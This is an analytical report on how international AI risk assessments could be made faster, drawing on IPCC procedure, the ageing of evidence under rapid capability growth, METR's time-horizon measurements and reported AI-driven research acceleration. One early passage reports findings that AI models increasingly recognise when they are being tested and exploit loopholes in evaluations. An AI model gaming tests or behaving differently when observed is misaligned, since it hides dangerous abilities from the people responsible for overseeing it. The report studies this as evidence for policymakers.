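# Faster and less formal ways to assess AI risk internationally

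## What an AI risk assessment is and who produces one

An AI risk assessment is a structured judgement of what existing evidence shows about the abilities of AI systems and the harm they may cause. Its readers are decision-makers, mostly in governments. Experts weigh published studies, test results, forecasts and incident records, then set out what is well established, what is disputed and what is not yet known. An international assessment does this for many countries at once, so that their officials can start negotiations from the same account of the facts. The best-known producer of international assessments is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. It brings governments and scientists together to assess climate research, and each round of reports takes several years.

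Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable AI models themselves, according to the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up. Governments that do have the expertise still face what the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks comes in slowly. Acting early may lock in a measure that does not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people open to serious harm. An assessment cannot end that dilemma, but a minister who has read a good, recent one at least knows how strong the evidence is when making a decision.

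### Assessments, evaluations, forecasts and regulations

People in AI use the word "assessment" loosely. Before OpenAI launched its model GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, it limited a preview to trusted partners. The US government had asked for the limit to leave time for what *AISN #77*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, calls "capabilities assessments" (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). A more exact name is model evaluations, which test what a particular AI system can do or how it behaves. An evaluation produces a result about one system on one set of tasks, and it is one of the inputs to a risk assessment.

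The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* shows what looking across the field adds to tests of individual models. In 2025, several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Each result concerned one company's product. Bengio and colleagues also looked across the field and found that models more often recognise when they are being tested, and more often exploit loopholes in the tests. They concluded that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release, a general conclusion about testing that one company's test of one model could hardly have supported.

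A forecast is a claim about what will happen. For the same edition, Bengio and colleagues used new research by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, to present scenarios and forecasts of AI progress. A single paragraph can contain both evidence and a forecast. For example, the UN panel cites a study's measurement that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. The panel then forecasts that, at this rate, AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) will soon finish work that takes human programmers days or weeks. The distinction matters because AI research has no widely accepted method for long-range prediction. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*,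 a post on the OECD's AI site, points out that expert estimates of when AI will reach a given level can differ by decades or even centuries.

A regulation, such as the European Union's AI Act, places legal duties on companies. Assessment writers deliberately avoid doing this. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and UN News (2026) describes the UN panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory. Assessments usually follow the IPCC's principle that they should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. In practice the separation is incomplete, because the choice of topics affects which problems ministers read about. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition leaves them out to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems.

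### Three tests of scientific advice

Scholars of scientific advice commonly judge it by its credibility, salience and legitimacy. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) defined these criteria in a study of how research reaches decision-makers, and *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), by most of the same researchers, returned to them. Advice is credible to a reader who thinks it meets scientific standards. It is salient if it bears on a choice the reader faces. It is legitimate if the reader thinks the process behind it was unbiased and fair, and gave due attention to the values and concerns of the different parties.

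Cash and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain why salience, credibility and legitimacy are all necessary. If one scientist advises one official, the scientist has to find out what the official needs to decide. Otherwise the advice won't be salient, and it will be useless however good the science is. If a second scientist contradicts the first, the official must choose whom to believe, so credibility matters too. If there is a second official with other interests, there will be an argument about legitimacy, over who picked the questions and whose concerns counted. An international assessment of AI has all of these complications because it involves dozens of governments and a divided research community.

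The tests measure perceptions, so one document can pass with one audience and fail with another. Cash and colleagues give the example of a survey of an underground water reserve on the American Great Plains. State officials trust the survey because the state's best geologists did the work and peers reviewed it, while local landowners distrust it because the geologists do not know the conditions on their land.

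Advice that fails badly on any single test is ineffective. The parties to the UN's biodiversity convention largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which was meant chiefly for them, because it addressed questions in which they had little interest. In the early years of the IPCC, participants from developing countries began to question the process because so few of their own scientists were involved.

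The tests are hard to satisfy together because a step that helps with one often hurts another. If officials help to set the questions, the answers are more likely to be useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics shaped the science. Scientists who shut officials out protect their own credibility but may answer questions nobody asked. A wider membership makes a process fairer but can shift the subject until the result no longer fits any particular decision. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, sees the same difficulty in the new UN panel. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke argues that too much government involvement can compromise a panel's scientific credibility, while complete isolation from governments can make its findings irrelevant to them.

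Cash and colleagues count timing as part of salience, because information that comes too late in the life of an issue fails to influence anyone, however sound it is. A faster assessment therefore does better on salience, but saving time probably means cutting back on expert review, which supports credibility, or consultation, which supports legitimacy.

An assessment can sometimes become more accurate, more relevant and fairer at the same time. Cash and colleagues note that scientists from developing countries can help achieve this by bringing missing knowledge to an assessment dominated by northern experts. Their best example is a set of computer models of the groundwater under southwest Nebraska. Farmers and water managers chose the questions, such as what a cap on pumping would do. Federal geologists built the models and submitted them to peer review, and local technicians measured the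 wells. Everyone involved came to accept the results. However, the collaboration began in the 1970s and grew through decades of repeated contact, which makes it a difficult example to follow for a body that has to publish within a year.

The framework also lacks guidance that a designer of fast assessments would want. Cash and colleagues built it from a literature review, workshops with practitioners and four sets of cases, on water, El Niño forecasts, crop research and fisheries. They argue that people reject advice that falls below certain thresholds, and that these thresholds vary by issue and over time. They do not say where the thresholds lie, and they write that they have found no formula for balancing the three attributes. Other fields have adopted the attributes anyway. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* applies them to health advice under the names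 quality, relevance and legitimacy.

### The 2023 proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

The idea of a climate-style panel for AI gained ground in 2023, as large language models came into wide public use. In July, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), a group that included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, outlined four possible international bodies in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. One was a Commission on Frontier AI, an intergovernmental body that would convene experts to establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. Their main argument for it was that some dangers may call for international action before they materialise, and that states can hardly prepare together while experts disagree about where the technology is heading.

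Ho and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their own design. A recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 scientific papers, and research on the risks of advanced AI offered nothing comparable. When governments nominate the experts, as they do for the IPCC, a mature discipline with settled methods helps those experts resist political pressure. AI had no such discipline, so broad representation might make agreement on the science harder to reach. Ho and colleagues suggested that the pace of AI could require more nimble advisory panels, with less institutional structure and less political authority.

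In October 2023, two weeks before the first international summit on AI safety, Suleyman and Schmidt (2023) called for an International Panel on AI Safety in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, an article for the *Financial Times*. Mustafa Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind and was then running another AI company; Eric Schmidt had been chief executive of Google. Their panel would do no primary research and propose no policies, which they expected would keep it cheap, impartial and free of conflicts of interest. It would gather others' findings on which models exist, what they can do and where they might be in three years.

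Eight days later, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a list of design principles in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. The seven signatories now included Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. They wanted a panel with members from around the world, stable funding, no regulatory power, and a remit limited to safety and security. Its analysis was to be independent of commercial bias, which is in tension with another of their principles, that the panel protect companies' intellectual property well enough for all the major developers to feel comfortable sharing detailed information with it. At least two of the signatories ran companies whose products such a panel would have to judge. They took the panel's name and purpose from the IPCC but asked only for "regular" evaluation and set no interval, which left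 open whether the IPCC's timetable would be fast enough for AI.

Some critics rejected the model outright. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, objected in *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* and called the IPCC's reports "supposedly authoritative".

### The bodies that followed

The summit took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. At its close, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that like-minded governments had agreed on an international advisory panel, which CEI took to be an IPCC for AI. The result was lighter. According to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, by Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, the United Kingdom led 28 countries and the European Union in launching a scientific report. This became the *International AI Safety Report*, which a team of independent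 experts has published yearly since January 2025, with shorter updates in between. Advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations comment on the drafts, but the writers decide what goes in.

The UN began its own process a year later. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, its member states committed to creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established on 26 August 2025, according to the UN. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity. They are to produce annual reports, as well as briefs on single issues when they see fit, and the panel expects to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who was also one of Ho's co-authors in 2023, chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel.

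Besides these two, several bodies have narrower tasks. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The British one, now called the AI Security Institute, also helps to staff the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*. The OECD runs an observatory of AI policy and keeps a record of AI incidents. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West. By the time Noema published *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, these scientists had met near London, in Beijing and in Venice, and had issued joint statements of concern.

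All this happened fast by the standards of climate science. The IPCC took nearly a decade to launch and two more years to publish its first report, according to the post on the OECD's site. The Bletchley process reached its first full edition in about 14 months. It was faster partly because government delegates approve the IPCC's key summaries line by line, whereas both AI assessments leave the final text to their writers. An assessment could be faster still with fewer reviewers, a smaller membership or evidence that no journal has checked. The UN panel released its first thematic brief in September 2026 as an "advance unedited version", according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

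The makers of a fast assessment have to judge how much formality they can remove before the assessment stops being reliable or accepted. It can fail in either way alone. Governments may ignore a small expert group's assessment because they were left out, even if the science is right. If every delegation has approved the text, it may still be out of date, with accurate descriptions of AI systems that are no longer in use.

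## How formal panels work and where the years go

The IPCC's sixth assessment cycle, the last one it has completed, ran from October 2015 to July 2023. The panel produced seven reports, more than in any earlier cycle (Connors, Pirani and colleagues, *IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors' Survey*, 2023). The main ones were three long volumes, each by a different working group, on the physical science of the climate, the impacts of climate change and ways to limit emissions. A shorter synthesis then drew them together. The physical-science volume was 19 months old when delegates adopted the synthesis's summary on 19 March 2023 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023*, 2023).

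### From questionnaire to approved text

Work on the physical-science volume began in September 2016, when the IPCC's secretariat sent governments and observer organisations a questionnaire about the policy questions and scientific topics they wanted it to cover. Experts met in Addis Ababa for five days the following May to draft an outline, and government delegates approved it in September 2017, according to the IPCC's *Sixth Assessment Report* web page. An outline is a list of chapter headings and bullet points. *New assessment cycle*, a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, treats it as a political document because governments can use it to influence the report's content before writing begins.

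The call for authors went out within days of that approval. Governments and observer organisations had six weeks to nominate people, and the bureaus (the elected scientists who lead the working groups) chose from the nominees in January 2018. The physical-science team had 234 members, all volunteers. Most were lead authors of a chapter, and 36 were review editors, who check that the authors properly consider substantive comments.

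The authors then wrote three drafts. Outside experts reviewed the first, experts and governments reviewed the second, and governments alone commented on the summary of the third. Authors must answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, and the IPCC later publishes the answers (IPCC, 2024). According to an IPCC infographic, 1,891 expert reviewers and 47 governments commented on the physical-science volume, making 23,462 comments on the first draft, 51,387 on the second and 3,158 on the last. The authors therefore had to write almost 75,000 replies, or about 320 each.

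At the end, delegates met to approve the roughly 30-page summary for policymakers line by line. They accepted the underlying report of some 2,500 pages as a whole. Once a working group has approved its summary, the full panel cannot change it, according to another fact sheet by the IPCC (2024).

The dates that the IPCC gives for the later stages, together with those for scoping and the choice of authors, show how long each step took:

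| Step | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping and agreement on the outline | September 2016 to September 2017 | nearly 12 months |
| Nomination and choice of authors | September 2017 to January 2018 | 4.5 months |
| Writing the first draft | January 2018 to April 2019 | 15 months |
| Expert review | 29 April to 23 June 2019 | 8 weeks |
| Revision | June 2019 to March 2020 | 8 months |
| Expert and government review | 2 March to 5 June 2020 | 14 weeks (8 planned) |
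| Revision | June 2020 to May 2021 | 11 months |
| Government comments on the summary | 4 May to 20 June 2021 | 7 weeks |
| Last changes and line-by-line approval | 20 June to 6 August 2021 | 7 weeks |

Writing and revising took about 34 of the 58 months. Scoping and recruitment took another 16, and the three review periods took little more than six in total. The pandemic lengthened the second review and probably the revision after it, so a normal cycle would be somewhat shorter.

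The evidence in a volume is older than the volume's publication date suggests. Under the IPCC (2021) timetable for the volume on impacts, new studies had to be submitted to a journal by 1 November 2020 and accepted by 1 September 2021. The volume came out on 28 February 2022, six months after the second cut-off. A paper finished in December 2020 was therefore too late to be included, even though the launch was still 14 months away.

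### What each step buys, and what could go

Scoping makes the report relevant to governments and gives them a stake in it. It takes a year, but the drafting meeting lasted only five days, and the rest of the time was spent waiting for nomination deadlines and the next plenary. A panel that covers the same topics each time could keep a standing outline and ask governments only for changes. This would save most of a year and lose little, as long as governments could still add a topic.

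The nomination round is meant to make the process fair, but it does so imperfectly. Connors and colleagues report that Europeans made up 39% of the physical-science team and Africans 9%. A panel with standing members would need this round only once every few years, but it would have less freedom to match the team to each report's subject.

The long writing periods are harder to shorten because authors have more and more to read. Connors and colleagues, who helped to run the working group, surveyed its authors and review editors in early 2022 and received 152 replies. They report that between the fourth and sixth assessments, the number of publications on climate change rose by more than 500% and the number of review comments by more than 260%. The average author team grew far less, and it shrank between the fifth assessment and the sixth. Authors suggested narrower reports and more use of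 existing review papers by other scientists, which 72% had found useful. They also complained about the software, because teams worked on the comments in separate spreadsheets, merged them by hand and sometimes answered the same comment twice. The easiest way to save time in the process would be a shared online tool, which would do so without making the reports less rigorous.

Expert review supports the report's credibility, and the IPCC (2024), in a fact sheet for reviewers, calls broad participation in it a core strength of its assessments. Shortening an eight-week review to four weeks would save a month at most, and would hurt the reviewers and ministries with the fewest staff. Dropping one of the two full rounds would save much more, because it would also remove the revision between them. In the sixth assessment, that would have saved about ten months. The IPCC already uses a single round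 for its synthesis report, sending the draft to governments and experts at the same time. With only one round, however, reviewers can't check whether the authors have dealt with their objections. That check matters more for a new and disputed subject than for a summary of volumes that have already passed review.

Line-by-line approval takes up little of an IPCC report's schedule, despite its reputation as the slow part. The session for the volume on emissions lasted from 21 March to 4 April 2022, according to the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention. For the physical-science volume, the final stage took a little over three months out of 58, including the round of government comments before the session. Governments that have agreed to every sentence of a summary find it hard to reject the science later, but the process also gives them influence over the wording. *Politics of approval*, another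 Cambridge University Press chapter, describes the session as governments' last opportunity to contain, control or elevate the meaning of climate change as the IPCC has written it. An AI panel that dropped only this step would still need more than four years per report.

### The 1.5 °C report as a speed test

In December 2015 the countries that had just adopted the Paris Agreement invited the IPCC to report by 2018 on the effects of 1.5 °C of global warming. The panel accepted in April 2016, held a scoping meeting in August and approved the outline in October, according to the IPCC's *Global Warming of 1.5 °C* web page. Delegates approved the summary in the first week of October 2018. The report's *Preface* describes the full IPCC procedure, with two rounds of formal review, a final round of government comments and line-by-line approval. The time from outline to approval was still half that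 of the physical-science volume.

| | 1.5 °C report | Physical-science volume |
|---|---|---|
| Outline to final approval | 24 months | 47 months |
| Outline to start of first review | 9 months | 20 months |
| First review | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Revision between reviews | 3.5 months | 8 months |
| Second review | 7 weeks | 14 weeks (8 planned) |
| Second review to final approval | 7 months | 14 months |
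| Authors and review editors | 91 | 234 |
| Publications used | more than 6,000 | 14,000 |
| Review comments | 42,001 | about 78,000 |

The reviews lasted about as long as those planned for the main volume. Time was saved on the writing between reviews, which went faster because the report had five chapters on one question. Each author still faced about 460 comments, compared with 330 each for the larger team. The evidence was also more recent, with a cut-off on 15 May 2018, less than five months before approval.

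Governments had asked for the report and named the year, so nobody contested the deadline, and scientists knew it was coming and produced new research for it. An AI panel could not count on either advantage. Even with both, the report took almost three years from invitation to approved text, and two years is probably close to the minimum for an intergovernmental report that keeps all the steps. Narrowing the question saves more time than any procedural change the IPCC has tried.

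### The dispute over the seventh assessment

The table of steps omits delays that can occur when governments fail to agree on the timetable itself. They have failed six times since 2024 to settle when the three volumes of the seventh assessment should appear.

The argument is about the second "global stocktake", the formal review of progress under the Paris Agreement, which ends at a climate summit in late 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three volumes finished in time for it. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted. They argue that a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of review, leave time to fill gaps in the research and let more countries take part (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*).

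Some of the objections describe real problems with moving faster, although the delay can look like obstruction by oil and coal producers, and a climate envoy from a Pacific island state called it a "travesty". Saudi Arabia asked for at least two months between government review periods, according to Third World Network, a group that follows the talks. Saudi delegates pointed out that each working group plans its own schedule, while a government has to review all three volumes without a separate team for each. Another argument was that researchers from developing countries need a lot of time to publish papers, so an early cut-off would exclude more of their work. At the 2025 meeting in Lima, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin noted, both camps appealed to the inclusion of developing countries. Supporters of a faster schedule meant countries that need the findings soon, while opponents meant countries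 that need time to contribute to them.

At the first of the six meetings, in Istanbul, delegates could have replaced the big assessment with a series of shorter special reports, but they chose the usual format, according to *IPCC*, an article by the climate news site Carbon Brief. Most countries then supported the faster timetable. A few "strenuously objected", which was enough to block it because the panel works by consensus.

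The IPCC has carried on without an agreed schedule. The IPCC's *WGI Implementation plan* (2025) has the physical-science volume ready for approval in May 2028, 38 months after the call for authors, compared with 47 months in the sixth cycle. For the other two volumes, delegates who met in Addis Ababa in October 2026 narrowed seven proposals to four. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four. Two would finish both volumes by September or October 2028, and the others would leave the volume on emissions until February or July 2029. Bomzan also notes that the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. Under all four options, only the physical-science volume would be ready by then.

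The October meeting ended without a decision on the timetable or the budget. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that the volumes could be published in time for the stocktake only if delegates reached an agreement by the end of 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting. Delegates met again online in early December and approved money for 2027 but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). By Skea's reckoning, that is too late for all three volumes to reach the stocktake. The budget is only partial, and Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical-science group, said work would continue "under very difficult conditions".

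The December session also tested meeting online, a popular idea for saving time. More than 30 African countries had warned beforehand of unreliable electricity and internet connections. Fewer than ten managed to take part, a negotiator from Chad says in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). In the authors' survey, scientists from developing countries had already been far less likely than others to see advantages in virtual work.

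This dispute should worry designers of an AI panel more than the length of the approval sessions. Approving a text takes days or weeks, but when governments control the schedule and budget, a handful of them can delay the work for years without disputing any finding. Fixing the publication dates in the founding document would remove much of that power, even if governments still approved the summary.

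### Two variants: IPBES and UNSCEAR

IPBES, the intergovernmental platform on biodiversity founded in 2012, resembles the IPCC in most respects, including line-by-line approval. However, it sets up a new group of experts for each assessment rather than keeping permanent working groups for science, impacts and responses. It also draws more freely on grey literature and on the knowledge of Indigenous peoples and local communities, because much of what people know about a forest or a fishery is never published in a journal. The IPCC also allows unpublished and non-journal sources, with extra checks, but its reports rely mainly on journal articles.

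With this flexibility, IPBES has produced reports about as fast as the IPCC's quicker ones. The IPBES *Global Assessment* of 2019 took 145 lead experts three years and used about 15,000 scientific and government sources. A fast-track assessment of pollinators took a little over two years, from the decision in December 2013 to approval in February 2016, about as long as the IPCC's 1.5 °C report took after its outline. Wider rules on evidence helped IPBES cover things that journals miss, but did not make it much faster, because it kept the drafts, reviews and plenary.

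UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on the effects of atomic radiation, gives governments less control over its findings. The General Assembly created it in 1955, when fallout from nuclear tests was causing alarm. Its 31 member states send scientists to a yearly session to review drafts and agree on the text. Governments can comment, but no plenary of diplomats approves the findings line by line, and the General Assembly receives the committee's reports without editing the science.

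UNSCEAR's full report on the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011 appeared in April 2014. The committee spent most of those three years collecting measurements and estimating doses. It saved time afterwards by publishing short papers in 2015, 2016 and 2017 that compared new research with the report's conclusions, and it issued a full update only in 2021. Its small membership makes this easier but limits its reach, because most countries have no seat. Radiation research also has agreed units and decades of health data, which AI research lacks, so scientists who disagree about radiation at least know what they are measuring.

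### Does consensus understate the risk?

A panel that must satisfy everyone may produce findings that are too mild. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) applies this criticism to AI. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Participants particularly liked the IPCC's division of work, in which independent teams build their own models and an overarching body compares the results and communicates a central view. But they said that the need for consensus exposed the IPCC to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk, and that its reports have understated the pace of climate change. An AI panel would face similar pressure, because companies and states both have strong reasons to present their systems as safe.

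The paper repeats this as a well-known weakness of the IPCC but does not measure it. The best evidence from elsewhere concerns sea level. In 2012 the climate scientists Stefan Rahmstorf, Grant Foster and Anny Cazenave compared earlier IPCC projections with observations and found that the sea was rising about 60% faster than the panel's best estimate. The IPCC's 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice sheets, because the authors found too little published research to quantify it. The omission was scientifically defensible, but a coastal planner who read only the range would have come away with too low a figure.

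Temperature is the main evidence for the reply. The same 2012 comparison found that warming had closely followed the projections. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, by Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, later checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007, some of them from IPCC reports, and found no general tendency to predict too little warming. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected about 0.3 °C of warming per decade if emissions continued unchecked, but the actual rate over the following decades was about 0.2 °C.

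So the charge holds for only some quantities. The panel did well where the physics was mature and many models agreed, but its estimates were too low where the science was young and the worst outcomes depended on a process that nobody could yet model. Most questions about advanced AI are of the second kind. Jackson and colleagues point out that loss of control over AI has no historical precedent, and that many current risk models may give only a lower bound because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. A panel that averaged such models would understate the danger even if no government interfered.

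It is also unclear how much of the caution comes from governments. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that scientists themselves lean towards mild predictions, because their profession values restraint and they fear raising a false alarm more than missing a real danger. If they are right, an independent group of experts would have the same bias, and ending government approval would remove only part of the caution.

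A consensus document can still report extreme possibilities if its authors don't have to agree on a single number. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how the IPCC does this. IPCC authors reach agreement by argument, without votes. Where they can't agree, they use standard terms tied to fixed ranges of probability, or set out the competing interpretations. In the summary of its 2021 physical-science volume, the IPCC warned that sea level rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions, and marked the statement low confidence. Government delegates approved the summary line by line, including that warning. The warning came 14 years after the IPCC report that left the ice sheets' acceleration out of its projected range for sea level rise.

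## How quickly an assessment of AI goes out of date

The IPCC's latest volume on climate impacts came out six months after its last cut-off for new papers, and its successor will not come out before 2028. Delays like these matter more for a report on AI, because the subject changes faster.

### The age of the evidence

If the publication lag is L months and a new edition appears every T months, the newest evidence in a report is L months old on the day it comes out and L + T months old just before the next edition. If people consult the report evenly over its life, that evidence is on average L + T/2 months old when they read it.

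If some measurable ability of AI systems doubles every *d* months, then when a report's evidence is *a* months old, the best systems' ability is 2^(*a*/*d*) times the report's figure. A yearly report with a two-month lag relies on evidence that is 14 months old just before the next edition. By then, the ability has grown fourfold if it doubles every seven months, and about 11-fold if it doubles every four months. The UN panel cites a range of four to seven months for software tasks.

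| | Six-year cycle | Yearly report | Update every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag (L) | 6 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| Age of evidence | 6 to 78 months | 2 to 14 months | 2 to 6 months |
| Average age | 42 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| Growth at average age, d = 7 | 64-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Growth at average age, d = 4 | about 1,400-fold | 4-fold | 2-fold |
| Growth at greatest age, d = 7 | about 2,300-fold | 4-fold | 1.8-fold |
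| Growth at greatest age, d = 4 | about 740,000-fold | 11-fold | 2.8-fold |

The six-year case uses the lag of the IPCC's impacts volume. Its largest numbers are not forecasts, since no one knows whether a four-month doubling could continue for six years. But they show that readers could learn almost nothing from a capability figure in a climate-style report about the systems in use by the end of the cycle.

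The formula for average age also shows where to save time. Halving the cycle lowers the average age by T/4, while halving the lag lowers it by L/2, so halving the cycle helps more only when T is greater than 2L. In the six-year case, the gain is 18 months from the cycle and three from the lag. In the yearly case it is three months against one. An update every four months with a two-month lag sits exactly at the break-even point, and anything more frequent gains more from faster review and editing than from extra editions. (For the greatest age, L + T, the break-even point is lower: halving the cycle helps more whenever T exceeds L.)

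A designer can also use the error that readers will tolerate to decide how often to publish. If the ability must never have more than doubled since the cut-off, the lag (L) plus the time between editions (T) can be no longer than the doubling time (d). With a two-month lag, a new edition is needed at least every five months if d is seven months, and at least every two months if d is four.

### How METR measures the doubling time

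The values of d come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In the post *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip describes METR's chart of task lengths as a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report*.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates the length of tasks an AI model can complete, measured by how long they take people. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task six times. Its success rate tends to fall as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the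 model usually needs much less time. These times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced employee who knew the code would be faster.

The measured growth rate of the horizon depends on the start date and the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses 228 tasks, gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The older set of 170 tasks gave 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The table's rows for d = 7 therefore use a rate close to the actual one between 2019 and 2025. An assessment with a cut-off in early 2019 would have been wrong by a factor of more than a thousand six years later.

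By early 2026, METR's test had too few hard tasks to measure the newest models precisely. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours and 20 minutes, and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the test's 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. METR later warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

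METR's researchers added much longer tasks, and more open-ended ones, to their tests for a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about 15-fold between the cut-off date of a yearly report and the publication of the next one.

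The wide intervals matter less for the ageing model because it needs only the doubling time, which is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, allowed for the uncertainty in the human times. It found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles all the horizons without changing their growth rate. However, the reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and the doubling time wrong.

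The value of d can also change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared four measures of progress and found that three had sped up since 2023. The best fit gave reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, a separate trend that was two to three times steeper. A single new technique seems to have changed the rate within a few months, so an assessment's estimate of how fast it will go out of date can also become outdated.

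### The acceleration at Anthropic

The most direct evidence that progress may be speeding up again is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

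The public part of the calculation uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research, but calls that figure substantially uncertain. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

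In the ageing model, doubling the pace halves d, which squares the growth factor. If task length sped up in proportion, the 11-fold growth in the yearly case would become 128-fold. At the 1.4 rate for all developers, it would be about 30-fold. The task-length data show no such jump so far. The 3.6 months in METR's November update is slightly longer than the 89 days METR measured in January, although the tasks were different.

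The pace could still rise further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to explain the observed doubling of progress. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power. AI helps mainly with methods, so methods must be improving two to three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better methods takes both experiments and labour. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when everyone works faster, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times. If each new model speeds up the researchers who build the next, d will keep shrinking, and a calculation with a fixed d will understate how fast a report ages.

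Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material, and several steps in the argument are assumptions. As ideas become harder to find, more of the extra labour goes into keeping up the same pace. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

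Anthropic's own assessment went out of date within days. In a filing for investors at the start of November, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

### Why longer tasks do not mean proportionally more risk

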